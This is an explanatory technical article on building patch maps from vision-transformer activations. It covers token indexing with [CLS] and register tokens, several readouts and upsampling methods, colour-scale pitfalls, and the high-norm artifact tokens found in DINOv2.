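# Mapping vision-transformer features back to image patches, and the artifact tokens that distort the maps

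## Patches, tokens and what a patch map shows

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. Engineers use vision transformers to classify images, match pictures with captions, outline objects and estimate depth. The network turns each patch into a vector, usually several hundred numbers long, called a patch token. It then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer updates all the tokens together, but every token keeps its place in the sequence.

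Because each patch token has a fixed place in the image, a researcher can compute a score from every token and lay the scores out on a grid in the shape of the image. This grid is a patch map, and the rule that turns a token into a score is a readout. A readout may measure the length of the token's vector, its similarity to another vector, or the strength of a feature, meaning a pattern in the token's numbers that tends to appear with some content, such as wheels. Bright cells mark the patches whose tokens score high. Patch maps are easy to make, but it is also easy to assign scores to the wrong patches or misinterpret the result.

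### From pixels to a sequence of tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which applies the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The network divides an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix $E$. The product, called the patch embedding, has $D$ numbers, and $D$ stays the same through all layers.

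A colour patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values. In the "Base" model, $D$ is 768, so this first step need not lose any detail. Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun (2021) point out in *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* that the embedding of a 16 by 16 patch can also, in principle, keep detail down to the single pixel.

The layers that follow treat their input as a set, with no built-in information about where each patch sits in the image, so the network needs position information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned vector, the position embedding, to each patch embedding. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. The researchers found that after training, patches close together had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Some newer models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE),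 which include position in each attention layer's comparison of tokens.

Two further kinds of token have no patch. The [CLS] token starts as a learned vector, the same for every image, and its final state often serves as the summary of the whole picture. Register tokens also start as learned vectors. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, added them so that the network has somewhere to keep information it would otherwise store in patch tokens, where it produces the artifact tokens that distort maps. They discard the registers at the output. For a model without registers, the sequence that enters the first layer is

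$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}},$$

where $x^n$ is the flattened $n$-th patch and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the position embeddings.

### What a layer does to a token

Each layer has two blocks, self-attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither replaces the token. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

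MSA stands for multi-head self-attention and LN for layer normalisation. Written out for the token at place $i$ after all $L$ layers, this becomes a plain sum,

$$z_L^i = z_0^i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a_\ell^i + m_\ell^i\right),$$

with $a_\ell^i$ the update from attention in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell^i$ the update from the MLP. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A patch map is a reading of the residual stream, or of something computed from it, at one chosen depth.

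Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in one token so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. In this design it acts only on the copy passed to a block. The token in the residual stream keeps its length, so two patch tokens in the same image can differ greatly in length even though the next block receives them at about the same size. Methods that use vector length as a readout depend on these differences in the residual stream.

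Self-attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. For each normalised token, an attention "head" computes three shorter vectors with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each of dimension $D_h$. The head then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

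The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of values from the whole sequence, including [CLS] and registers. Each layer of a Base model runs 12 heads in parallel, concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix to get the update $a_\ell^i$. Saying that token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ means that $A_{ij}$ is large.

The MLP consists of two layers of weights with a nonlinear function between them, and the network applies the same MLP to every token separately. Without the attention blocks, a patch's token would depend only on that patch and its position, so any information it contains about the rest of the image comes through attention.

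### Finding the patch that belongs to a token

A common input is a 224 × 224 pixel image divided into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Since 224 / 14 = 16, the grid has 16 rows and 16 columns, which makes 256 patch tokens. The tokens usually run left to right, row by row from the top.

Suppose the model places one [CLS] token and four registers in front of the patches. The sequence then has 261 tokens, and the first patch sits at position 5, counting from 0. For a token at sequence position $t$, with $s$ extra tokens in front and $g$ patches in each row, the rule is

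$$n = t - s, \qquad \text{row} = \lfloor n/g \rfloor, \qquad \text{column} = n \bmod g.$$

Subtracting 5 from position 137, for example, gives patch 132. Since 132 = 8 × 16 + 4, the patch lies in row 8, column 4, again counting from 0. Its pixels run from x = 4 × 14 = 56 to 69 and from y = 8 × 14 = 112 to 125. These are coordinates in the 224-pixel image that entered the network. If software resized or cropped a photograph first, one has to undo that step to find the patch in the original.

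If someone accounts for the [CLS] token but forgets the registers, they subtract 1 instead of 5, get patch 136, and mark row 8, column 8. That mark is four patches too far to the right, which is 56 pixels or a quarter of the image's width. If the correct patch is in the last four columns, the mark wraps around to the left side of the next row.

The mistake does not always cause an error. If a program strips only the [CLS] token from the full sequence, 260 vectors remain, too many for a 16-by-16 grid, so reshaping them fails. But if the program converts a single position, such as that of the highest-scoring token, to a grid location, it runs without an error and puts a tidy-looking mark on the wrong part of the picture.

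The same position also corresponds to different places in different models. With patches of 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image gives a 14-by-14 grid. Position 137, again with five tokens in front, is still patch 132, but 132 = 9 × 14 + 6, so the patch lies in row 9, column 6, at pixels x 96 to 111 and y 144 to 159. If an implementation put its registers at the end of the sequence, the patch number would be the position minus 1. The order can't be inferred from the number of tokens alone, so it is worth checking in the code before trusting any map.

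Image size also affects how well a patch map lines up with the image. According to Meta AI's model card, DINOv3, one of the models described below, crops any side that is not a multiple of 16 pixels to the nearest smaller multiple. An image 230 pixels wide is cropped to 224, so a map stretched over the full 230 will be slightly misaligned.

### The models in this literature

Most research on patch maps uses a handful of published models. They share the architecture above, with small variations, and differ mainly in their training.

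Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced DINO in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) and trained it on ImageNet photographs without the labels. A "student" network receives large and small crops of an image, and training pushes its output for each crop towards a "teacher" network's output for a different, large crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

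*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) keeps this objective and adds a second one that works on single patches. It hides some patches from the student but not the teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output at the hidden positions. The researchers assembled 142 million images, trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters, and distilled the smaller versions from it by training small networks to imitate the large one. A short final phase used images 518 pixels on a side, which gives a grid of 37 by 37 patches.

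*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the recipe up to 6.7 billion parameters and a training set built around 1.7 billion web images. It also added "Gram anchoring", a penalty that keeps the similarities between patch tokens close to those in an earlier state of the same model. The DINOv3 family includes smaller distilled vision transformers and some convolutional networks, which have no patch tokens in the sense used here.

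To build CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. For a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. OpenCLIP is an open-source reproduction of CLIP. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports OpenCLIP models trained on up to two billion public pairs and finds that they scale differently from OpenAI's originals despite identical architectures. A result for one therefore suggests, but does not establish, the same result for the other.

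DeiT-III is the model trained on ordinary labels. In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) trained plain vision transformers to predict each image's ImageNet category, using the version of ImageNet with about a thousand categories or the one with about 21,000.

The name of a model family is not always enough to determine how many tokens to drop, because registers were introduced after some families had been released. Facebook Research's code repository lists DINOv2 in four sizes without registers, and lists the versions with registers separately under names ending in "_reg". These were added on 26 October 2023, according to a copy of the repository's notes on Ecosyste.ms. The comparison table in the DINOv3 paper gives DINOv2 four registers, which is true only of these later versions. Every DINOv3 vision transformer has four. Darcet and colleagues also trained DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models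 with registers for their experiments, but the standard releases of both families have none.

| Model | Patch side in pixels | Tokens without a patch | Sequence length at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 16 or 8 | [CLS] | 197 or 785 |
| DINOv2, original release | 14 | [CLS] | 257 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 14 | [CLS] and 4 registers | 261 |
| DINOv3 | 16 | [CLS] and 4 registers | 201 |
| CLIP | 32, 16 or 14 | [CLS] | 50, 197 or 257 |
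| OpenCLIP, sizes shared with CLIP | 32, 16 or 14 | [CLS] | 50, 197 or 257 |
| DeiT-III | 16 or 14 | [CLS] | 197 or 257 |

### Where a feature is active and what made it active

A reader may want to learn two things from a patch map: which tokens a feature is active at, and which part of the image made it active. People confuse the two without noticing, usually in the caption. For example, "the feature fires on the wheel" can mean that the token for the wheel's patch scores high, or that the wheel's pixels produced the score.

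A correctly indexed patch map places each token at the patch it came from. This is possible because each patch has its own token, and the transformer keeps the number of tokens constant and never reorders them. Token 132 in the last layer is therefore the same running sum that began with patch 132. To build the map, one can drop the token that has no patch and put every other token back where its patch was. Ranftl and colleagues rely on the same correspondence when they build networks for depth estimation and segmentation.

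The second matter is open because the architecture fixes a token's index but not its contents. Suppose one head gives token 132 an attention weight of 0.9 on token 40. Nearly all of what that head adds to token 132 comes from token 40, whose patch is in row 2, column 8. If the addition activates the feature, the map highlights row 8, column 4, but the pixels responsible may be six rows higher and four columns to the right. They may also be somewhere else, since token 40 may have collected the information from another token in an earlier layer. Information can travel this far even in the lowest layers, where Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that attended to most of the image.

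Training does not ensure that a patch token describes its own patch either. The loss for DINO, CLIP and DeiT-III is computed only from the output of the [CLS] token, so no term in it compares a patch token with its own patch. DINOv2 does have a loss on patch tokens, but Oquab and colleagues hide some patches from the student, which then receives no pixels from those places. If the token for a hidden patch still has a feature for fur, the map will correctly show the feature as active at that patch, but all the evidence for the fur will have come from other patches.

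In ordinary images, the patch where a feature scores high is often the patch that caused the score. The residual stream carries each patch's own embedding forward, so a token on a wheel may well score high for wheels because of the wheel. How far this holds in deep layers varies with the model and the depth. The map looks the same whether or not the patch caused the score, so finding the cause requires altering parts of the image and measuring the change in score, or tracing the score back through the attention and MLP blocks to the input.

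## How to turn internal activations into a map over the image

Making a patch map takes six steps:

1. Choose a layer, and the point within it at which to record the tokens.
2. Drop the tokens that have no patch, meaning [CLS] and any registers.
3. Apply a readout to get a score for each patch.
4. Put the scores on the grid, using the indexing rule given above.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
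6. Choose the range of scores that the colours cover.

Steps 2 and 4 have one right answer for each model, but the choices in the other steps depend on what the map is for. A caption should state those choices, because a reader can't work them out from the finished map.

A patch's token also depends on how the image is cropped. Wang and Ma (2026), in *A Patch is More Than a Token*, gave DINOv3 the same patch with small changes of scale, position and surrounding context, and got a different token each time. A map therefore shows each patch under only one set of viewing conditions. A pattern that matters to an argument is worth checking by shifting the crop a little and making the map again.

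### Where in the network to record the tokens

The last layer is the usual starting point. Siméoni and colleagues tested every layer of the largest DINOv3 model on five kinds of task. Classification and segmentation improved steadily with depth. Depth estimation, tracking and the matching of points between views peaked around layer 32 of 40, but performance there was only slightly better than at the last layer. These results don't show that each token describes only its own patch, because a layer can be useful for segmentation even when that isn't true.

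Within a layer, one can record the block output (the residual stream at that depth) or the attention keys or values. The best early results for finding objects with DINO came from the keys of its last attention layer. Siméoni and colleagues found that using the keys did not carry over reliably to other models, and used the block output for all of them. The block output is a sensible default unless the aim is to study attention itself.

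A map of token length has to use activations recorded before layer normalisation, because normalisation brings every token to length $\sqrt{D}$, about 27.7 when $D$ is 768. The learned scale and offset then make the lengths differ again, but these differences don't match those in the residual stream.

For most other readouts, after is safer. In their largest models, Siméoni and colleagues found a few channels (positions in the token's list of numbers) with huge values in every patch of every image. Removing these channels from a trained model made little difference to its results, so they seem to hold little information, but they can dominate a similarity score. For example, the tokens (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, because they share the 10 in the third channel. Without that channel, their similarity would be 0.

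The final layer normalisation scales these channels down, and Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying it to last-layer tokens. They warn against applying it to earlier layers, because the network learned its scale and offset only for the last layer. For earlier layers, they standardise each channel over many patches instead. Even at the last layer, some models did badly with the final normalisation in their point-matching tests, so they ran every model both ways and reported the better result.

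### Token length and similarity to an anchor

The simplest readout is the norm, or length, of the token:

$$s_i = \lVert z_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{c} z_{i,c}^2}.$$

A norm map is a quick diagnostic for finding tokens that are unusual for the model, including the high-norm tokens behind many artifacts. Reading it as a map of importance is a mistake because the norm ignores the direction of the feature vector, which holds most of the information that distinguishes, for example, a wheel from a cloud.

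Cosine similarity does the opposite. One picks an anchor patch $a$, for example by clicking on it, and compares every other token with its token:

$$s_i = \frac{z_a \cdot z_i}{\lVert z_a \rVert\, \lVert z_i \rVert}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the length of the feature vectors. A high score means the model represents a patch much like the anchor. Siméoni and colleagues made such maps from images of 4096 by 4096 pixels, a grid of 256 by 256 patches. They also used the score to track objects through video. Given object outlines in the first frame, they labelled each patch in a later frame by a weighted vote among the most similar patches in earlier frames.

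The map usually fails because of a bad anchor token. If the anchor is an artifact token, the map may highlight other artifact tokens and miss the object under the cursor. Even with a good anchor, moving one patch to the side can change the map, so a single click is weak evidence. Shared channels like the one in the example above also make the map bright everywhere.

A small grid shows how far the two readouts can disagree. Suppose an image has 4 by 4 patches and each token has only two numbers. A wheel fills the middle of the picture and sky runs along the top. The tokens are

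$$
\begin{array}{cccc}
(0,3) & (0,4) & (0,12) & (0,3)\\
(3,4) & (5,0) & (4,0) & (0,4)\\
(4,3) & (4,0) & (5,0) & (3,4)\\
(0,2) & (4,3) & (3,4) & (0,2)
\end{array}
$$

With the token in row 1, column 1 as the anchor, counting from 0, the two maps are

$$
\text{norm: }
\begin{bmatrix}
3 & 4 & 12 & 3\\
5 & 5 & 4 & 4\\
5 & 4 & 5 & 5\\
2 & 5 & 5 & 2
\end{bmatrix}
\qquad
\text{cosine: }
\begin{bmatrix}
0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
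0.6 & 1 & 1 & 0\\
0.8 & 1 & 1 & 0.6\\
0 & 0.8 & 0.6 & 0
\end{bmatrix}
$$

The sky patch in row 0, column 2 has by far the greatest norm and ties for the lowest similarity. The patch in row 1, column 2 matches the anchor perfectly, but eight patches, including the sky patch, have greater norms. The norm map and the similarity map are both correct, but they highlight different parts of the picture, so labelling either one "what the model focuses on" would be misleading.

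### Principal components as colours

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives an overview without an anchor. It finds the directions along which the tokens vary most. With $\bar z$ as the mean token and $u_k$ as the $k$-th direction, the scores for patch $i$ are

$$c_{ik} = u_k \cdot (z_i - \bar z), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3.$$

The three scores set the patch's red, green and blue values. Patches with similar colours have similar tokens, at least along these three directions. Masking the background before computing the components can increase the contrast within an object, as Siméoni and colleagues did for some of their pictures.

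These maps are attractive, but people read too much into them. A direction $u_k$ and its opposite $-u_k$ describe the variation equally well, so three components have eight possible combinations of sign. The components can also be assigned to the three colour channels in six ways, so the same tokens produce 48 equally valid pictures. Siméoni and colleagues report that they looked at all the combinations and printed the most compelling one. This is harmless if the map is meant to show where the boundaries lie, but the individual colours have no meaning of their own.

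Colours are comparable between images only if the images share one set of components. Computing the PCA separately for each photograph may make a dog green in one and purple in the next, even when its tokens are nearly the same. In *PixelUp*, Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026) use one set of components to compare several methods on the same image, and judge only the boundaries and the evenness of colour within objects. A few extreme tokens can also dominate a component, leaving the rest of the picture almost uniform. Three directions out of 768 may leave out most of the variation, so two patches with the same colour can have quite different tokens.

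### Similarity to a text

CLIP's text network makes it possible to ask for a map of a word. One writes a phrase such as "a photo of a wheel", computes its text embedding $e_t$, and compares it with each patch:

$$s_i(t) = \cos\left(W\,\text{LN}(z_i),\; e_t\right).$$

$W$ is the learned matrix that CLIP uses to project the [CLS] token into the space it shares with text. Given a list of phrases, one can label each patch with the phrase that scores highest. The method needs no further training and, unlike the other readouts, produces text labels.

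The weakness is $W$, because CLIP's training compared only the [CLS] token with captions and so didn't train $W$ to work on patch tokens. $W$ still works on them to some extent because the [CLS] token gathers its content from the patches. The values in the last attention layer can be a better place to record activations here than the block output, since the [CLS] token's last attention update is a weighted average of those values.

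Picking the highest-scoring phrase also hides weak matches. If the list contains "wheel", "sky" and "grass", a patch showing a dog still gets one of those labels. *ElasticDino* (Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues, 2026) reports results for this kind of labelling with a Base-size CLIP model and ordinary interpolation, measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area they cover together, then averages over the classes. CLIP scored 51.25% on the everyday objects of the VOC dataset but only 9.05% on ADE20K, which has many more classes (150). A text map can therefore be informative for a common object but close to useless for choosing among many fine categories.

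### Sparse-autoencoder features

The readouts so far need an anchor or a phrase, or else pick out whatever varies most in the picture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a large list of candidate features learned from the model's own activations. It is a small network that describes each token as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard form. The encoder turns a token $x$ with $d$ numbers into a list $f(x)$ of $n$ feature activations. The $k$-th activation is

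$$f_k(x) = \max\left(0,\; \omega_k \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + \beta_k\right).$$

Each feature has its own learned vector $\omega_k$ and learned number $\beta_k$, while all features share the learned offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. Taking the maximum with 0 is an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder tries to rebuild the token from the activations:

$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

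Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to 0. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The dictionary has many more features than a token has numbers. Stevens and colleagues learned 24,576 features for tokens of 768 numbers, 32 times as many.

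To map feature $k$, one runs the encoder on every patch token and takes the $k$-th activation:

$$s_i = f_k(x_i).$$

Most patches score exactly 0, so the map usually shows a few bright areas on a dark background. The encoder processes each token separately, without using neighbouring patches, so if a feature covers a connected region, the tokens already contained that spatial pattern. Tokens need the same preprocessing as in training before they enter the encoder. Stevens and colleagues subtract the mean activation and rescale each token to length 1, and skipping either step would give wrong activations without any error message.

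SAE features are initially identified only by number. To name one, researchers run the SAE over a large image collection, sort the patches by the feature's activation, and look for what the top ones have in common. Stevens and colleagues also built a tool that goes from patches to features. The user marks some patches, and the tool adds up their feature activations, picks the strongest features, and retrieves other images in which those features are most active. For example, marking a blue jay's wing brings up pictures of blue feathers.

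People can mislabel a feature because they are good at finding a theme in a handful of pictures. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that was active on Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, and inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag. They then searched for an equivalent in DINOv2 and found a feature that was also active on the Brazilian pictures. Its strongest examples in ImageNet were lamps, so they would have been wrong to call it a Brazil feature, as they would have done if they had looked only at the pictures they started with.

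It therefore helps to test a proposed name on images where the feature should stay inactive, as they did with the Argentinian flag. It also helps to look at moderate activations as well as the strongest, since a feature may be active on thousands of patches that look nothing like the top ten. The image collection matters too, because a search can only return what the collection contains.

A stronger test is to change the feature and see what happens. Stevens and colleagues reduced the "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, and the classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) instead shifts the patch tokens along a feature's direction and reconstructs an image from them, so that the effect is visible. These tests show what the feature does, but not which pixels activated it, and the most active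 patch may not be the cause. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe, for example, a "roaring face" feature that depends on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth.

SAE maps also depend on how well the dictionary reconstructs each token. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that SAEs built only from high-norm or register tokens gave reconstructions with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the originals, lower than for SAEs built from all tokens. A large reconstruction error $\lVert x_i - \hat x_i \rVert$ at a patch is therefore a reason to distrust the feature map there.

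### Attention from the [CLS] token

The last readout uses the attention weights in place of the tokens. For one head $h$ in one layer, the score of patch $i$ is the weight that the [CLS] token gives it:

$$s_i = A^{(h)}_{\text{CLS},\,i}.$$

An attention head's map shows where that head gathers information for the image summary. People usually take the maps from the last layer and either show each head's map separately or average them. This method became popular after the original DINO paper included last-layer maps that traced the outline of the main object.

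Averaging over heads can hide a small object that one head picks out and the other eleven don't. Attention weights also leave out the length of the value vectors. A patch contributes its weight times its value, $A_{\text{CLS},i}\, v_i$, through each head. A patch with weight 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 therefore adds a vector of length 0.05. One with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 adds twice as much, yet looks five times dimmer on the map. High-attention tokens in empty background can also dominate the map, and even a clean attention map does not establish what the model's output relied on.

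### Enlarging the grid

The scores now form a grid of perhaps 16 by 16, which has to cover 224 by 224 pixels. The simplest way to enlarge the grid is to fill each patch's square with one colour. This method, nearest-neighbour upsampling, looks crude but adds nothing to the data.

Most software uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the scores of the four nearest patch centres according to distance. This makes the map smoother, but the precision it seems to add is false. Suppose two neighbouring patches, each 14 pixels wide, score 1 and 0.2. The interpolated score falls linearly between their centres and reaches 0.5 at 8.75 pixels from the first. If the second patch scored 0, it would reach 0.5 at 7 pixels. The apparent edge moves almost two pixels because one score changed, and neither position is based on the object's true edge.

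It also matters whether one enlarges the scores or the tokens. Interpolating halfway between the tokens (5, 0) and (0, 5) gives (2.5, 2.5), whose norm is about 3.5, so a norm map made from enlarged tokens would have a dark seam between two patches whose norms are both 5. The network never computed the in-between vector, so for interpretation it is safer to score the original tokens and then enlarge the scores. Engineers often prefer to enlarge the tokens first. *DINO Soars* (2026), on labelling satellite and aerial images, points out that comparing text with enlarged features gives a score for every pixel, which can be used directly as a segmentation.

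Learned upsamplers do this enlarging with help from the photograph. Many of them compute the vector for pixel $p$ as a weighted average of the tokens $z_q$ of patches in some neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(p)$:

$$\hat z_p = \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} w_{pq}\, z_q, \qquad w_{pq} = \frac{\exp\left(Q_p \cdot K_q / \sqrt{d_{\text{enc}}}\right)}{\sum_{q' \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \exp\left(Q_p \cdot K_{q'} / \sqrt{d_{\text{enc}}}\right)}.$$

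The query $Q_p$ describes the image at pixel $p$, the key $K_q$ describes the area of patch $q$, and $d_{\text{enc}}$ is the dimension of both vectors. Bilinear interpolation is also a weighted average, but its weights depend only on distance. With query-key weights, a blue pixel next to a red car can take most of its vector from a blue sky patch even when the car patch is nearer, so the map's edge follows the edge in the photograph.

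*AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of how much of the improvement from upsampling comes from the photograph. Its upsampler works with any vision model without retraining. On the COCO dataset, with a small DINOv2 model, a simple classifier applied to every pixel scored 59.48% mIoU after bilinear interpolation and 62.16% after AnyUp. A version trained to choose its weights using only colour and position, without the DINOv2 tokens, scored 61.97%, which is about nine-tenths of the gain. A crisp outline in an upsampled map is therefore mostly evidence about the photograph and should not count as evidence that the tokens represent the outline.

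Mizrahi and colleagues compared several upsamplers in the same set-up. Their own method, ElasticDino, enlarges the tokens in stages and uses the image to select the nearby position from which each pixel takes its vector. LoftUp and JAFAR are attention-based methods from 2025, and UPLiFT (2026) enlarges the tokens step by step using small neighbourhoods. The first two columns below give mIoU for a classifier trained on the enlarged DINOv2 features. The last column uses CLIP's text similarity with no training.

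| Method | COCO, trained classifier | Cityscapes, trained classifier | VOC, CLIP text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 56.17 | 54.05 | – |
| Bilinear | 59.03 | 59.37 | 51.25 |
| LoftUp | 61.62 | 62.13 | 38.73 |
| JAFAR | 60.32 | 61.58 | 63.99 |
| AnyUp | 60.68 | 60.99 | 57.59 |
| UPLiFT | 61.10 | 65.02 | – |
| ElasticDino | 62.72 | 61.33 | 58.43 |

The last column matters most for patch maps. LoftUp beats bilinear interpolation when a new classifier can adapt to its output, but scores well below it when the text embeddings are left unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues found the same problem when they applied a classifier trained on the original DINOv2 tokens to upsampled ones without retraining it. On ADE20K, the classifier scored 39.73% with bilinear interpolation, 40.83% with AnyUp and 4.27% with LoftUp. LoftUp evidently changes the vectors in a way that stops the old classifier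 from working on them. An SAE encoder is also a fixed set of directions learned from original tokens, so it will probably fail on LoftUp's output too.

No method is best on every dataset. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with thin poles and distant signs, ElasticDino trails UPLiFT by almost four points. Mizrahi and colleagues attribute this to small objects, and add that ElasticDino struggles with holes smaller than a patch. Singh and colleagues, who tested more models, found that on Cityscapes JAFAR and AnyUp did worse on average than bilinear interpolation, by 0.75 and 1.63 points, while their own PixelUp did 5.3 points better. The two comparisons give conflicting results for AnyUp, which suggests that the ranking depends on the model and the test set-up.

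PixelUp takes object boundaries from a second network, a convolutional version of DINOv3. Singh and colleagues found that removing this guidance lowered scores by 3.32 points on average. The guidance is a drawback for interpreting a model, because when PixelUp enlarges a CLIP map, some of the neat object shapes may reflect what DINOv3 learned rather than CLIP.

Upsamplers can also put a score in the wrong place. In JAFAR, any pixel can use information from any patch, and Wimmer and colleagues found that this sometimes included distant, unrelated areas. They therefore restricted AnyUp to nearby patches. *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025) reports that artifact tokens can also disrupt FeatUp, an earlier upsampler, on some images.

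Using a larger image avoids most of this because it produces a finer grid of real tokens. But attention computation grows with the square of the number of patches, and many models perform poorly at sizes far from those used in training. Plain squares are the best choice when a map is meant as evidence. A learned upsampler is fine for an illustration if it is identified in the caption.

### Choosing the colour scale

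Plotting software usually stretches the colours to fit each image. The lowest score gets the darkest colour, the highest gets the brightest, and everything else falls in between:

$$\text{brightness}_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}.$$

Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum gives every map a patch at full brightness, even when the feature is barely active. Suppose a wheel feature reaches 8.0 on a photograph of a bicycle and 0.4 on a photograph of an empty field, with a minimum of 0 in both. Both maps have a patch at full brightness, so the model appears to have found a wheel in both pictures. On the bicycle map's scale, a patch scoring 0.4 would have a brightness of 0.05 and be almost invisible.

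A single token can also distort the scale within one image. In the norm map of the small grid above, scores run from 2 to 12, so the patches with norm 5 get a brightness of 0.3. If the sky patch had a norm of 4 instead of 12, the range would be 2 to 5, and those same patches would get a brightness of 1.

The remedy is to fix the range before looking at individual images. For cosine similarity, −1 to 1 works, or 0 to 1 if negative values don't matter. For an SAE feature, the range can run from 0 to a high percentile of the feature's activations over a large image collection, so that a few extreme patches don't set the scale. Patches above the limit will then all look alike, which the caption should mention. For principal components, the images need to share both the components and the range.

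Attention weights also need to be corrected for sequence length, because each row sums to 1. Uniform attention gives each token a weight of about 0.005 in a sequence of 197 tokens, but only about 0.0007 in one of 1,370. Multiplying the weights by the number of tokens makes both values 1, so maps of different sizes can be compared.

Sometimes a color range that changes from image to image is the right choice. To compare ways of suppressing high-norm tokens, Siméoni and colleagues show norm maps of the same photographs from several versions of a model, using one range per photograph across all the versions. Readers can compare the versions along each photograph's row, as intended, but the same yellow can stand for different norms in different rows.

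## How to recognise artifact tokens and the damage they do to a map

Many vision transformers produce norm maps and attention maps with a few very bright patches in dull parts of the photograph, such as sky or a bare wall. Darcet and colleagues traced these spots to a small group of tokens after noticing that DINOv2 worked poorly with LOST, a method that uses a model's patch features to find objects in photographs without labels. LOST located an object correctly in 61.9% of VOC 2007 images with DINO's features but in only 35.3% with DINOv2's, even though DINOv2 did very well at segmentation and depth estimation.

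### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

The researchers compared the norms of the output tokens in a Base-size DINO and in DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model. Most patch tokens in DINOv2-g had a norm between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group had much higher norms. DINO had no such group. The researchers picked a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of the DINOv2-g tokens exceeded it, or about six per image on a grid of 16 by 16 patches.

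In DINOv2-g, which has 40 layers, the high-norm tokens separate from the rest around layer 15. They appeared only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes tested, which ranged from Tiny to giant.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each patch and its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before attention had mixed information between patches. Patches that ended up with high-norm tokens were more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. Most of them show uniform background, which adds little to what their neighbours already show.

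Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the high-norm tokens contain. A linear probe is a very simple model that predicts something from a token, so it succeeds only if the token contains the relevant information in an easily readable form.

| Probe on DINOv2-g | Ordinary token | High-norm token | [CLS] token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: exact patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Position: average distance from the true patch | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
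| Pixels: reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The position probe predicts where in the grid a token came from. Every token starts with this information in its position embedding, so the probe's lower accuracy on high-norm tokens means that much of the information has been lost or has become hard to read.

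The pixel probe reconstructs a patch's pixels from its token. Uniform patches should be easy to reconstruct because they have little detail, yet the error is higher for high-norm tokens. This suggests that the tokens have lost local content and that the patches themselves are probably not the cause.

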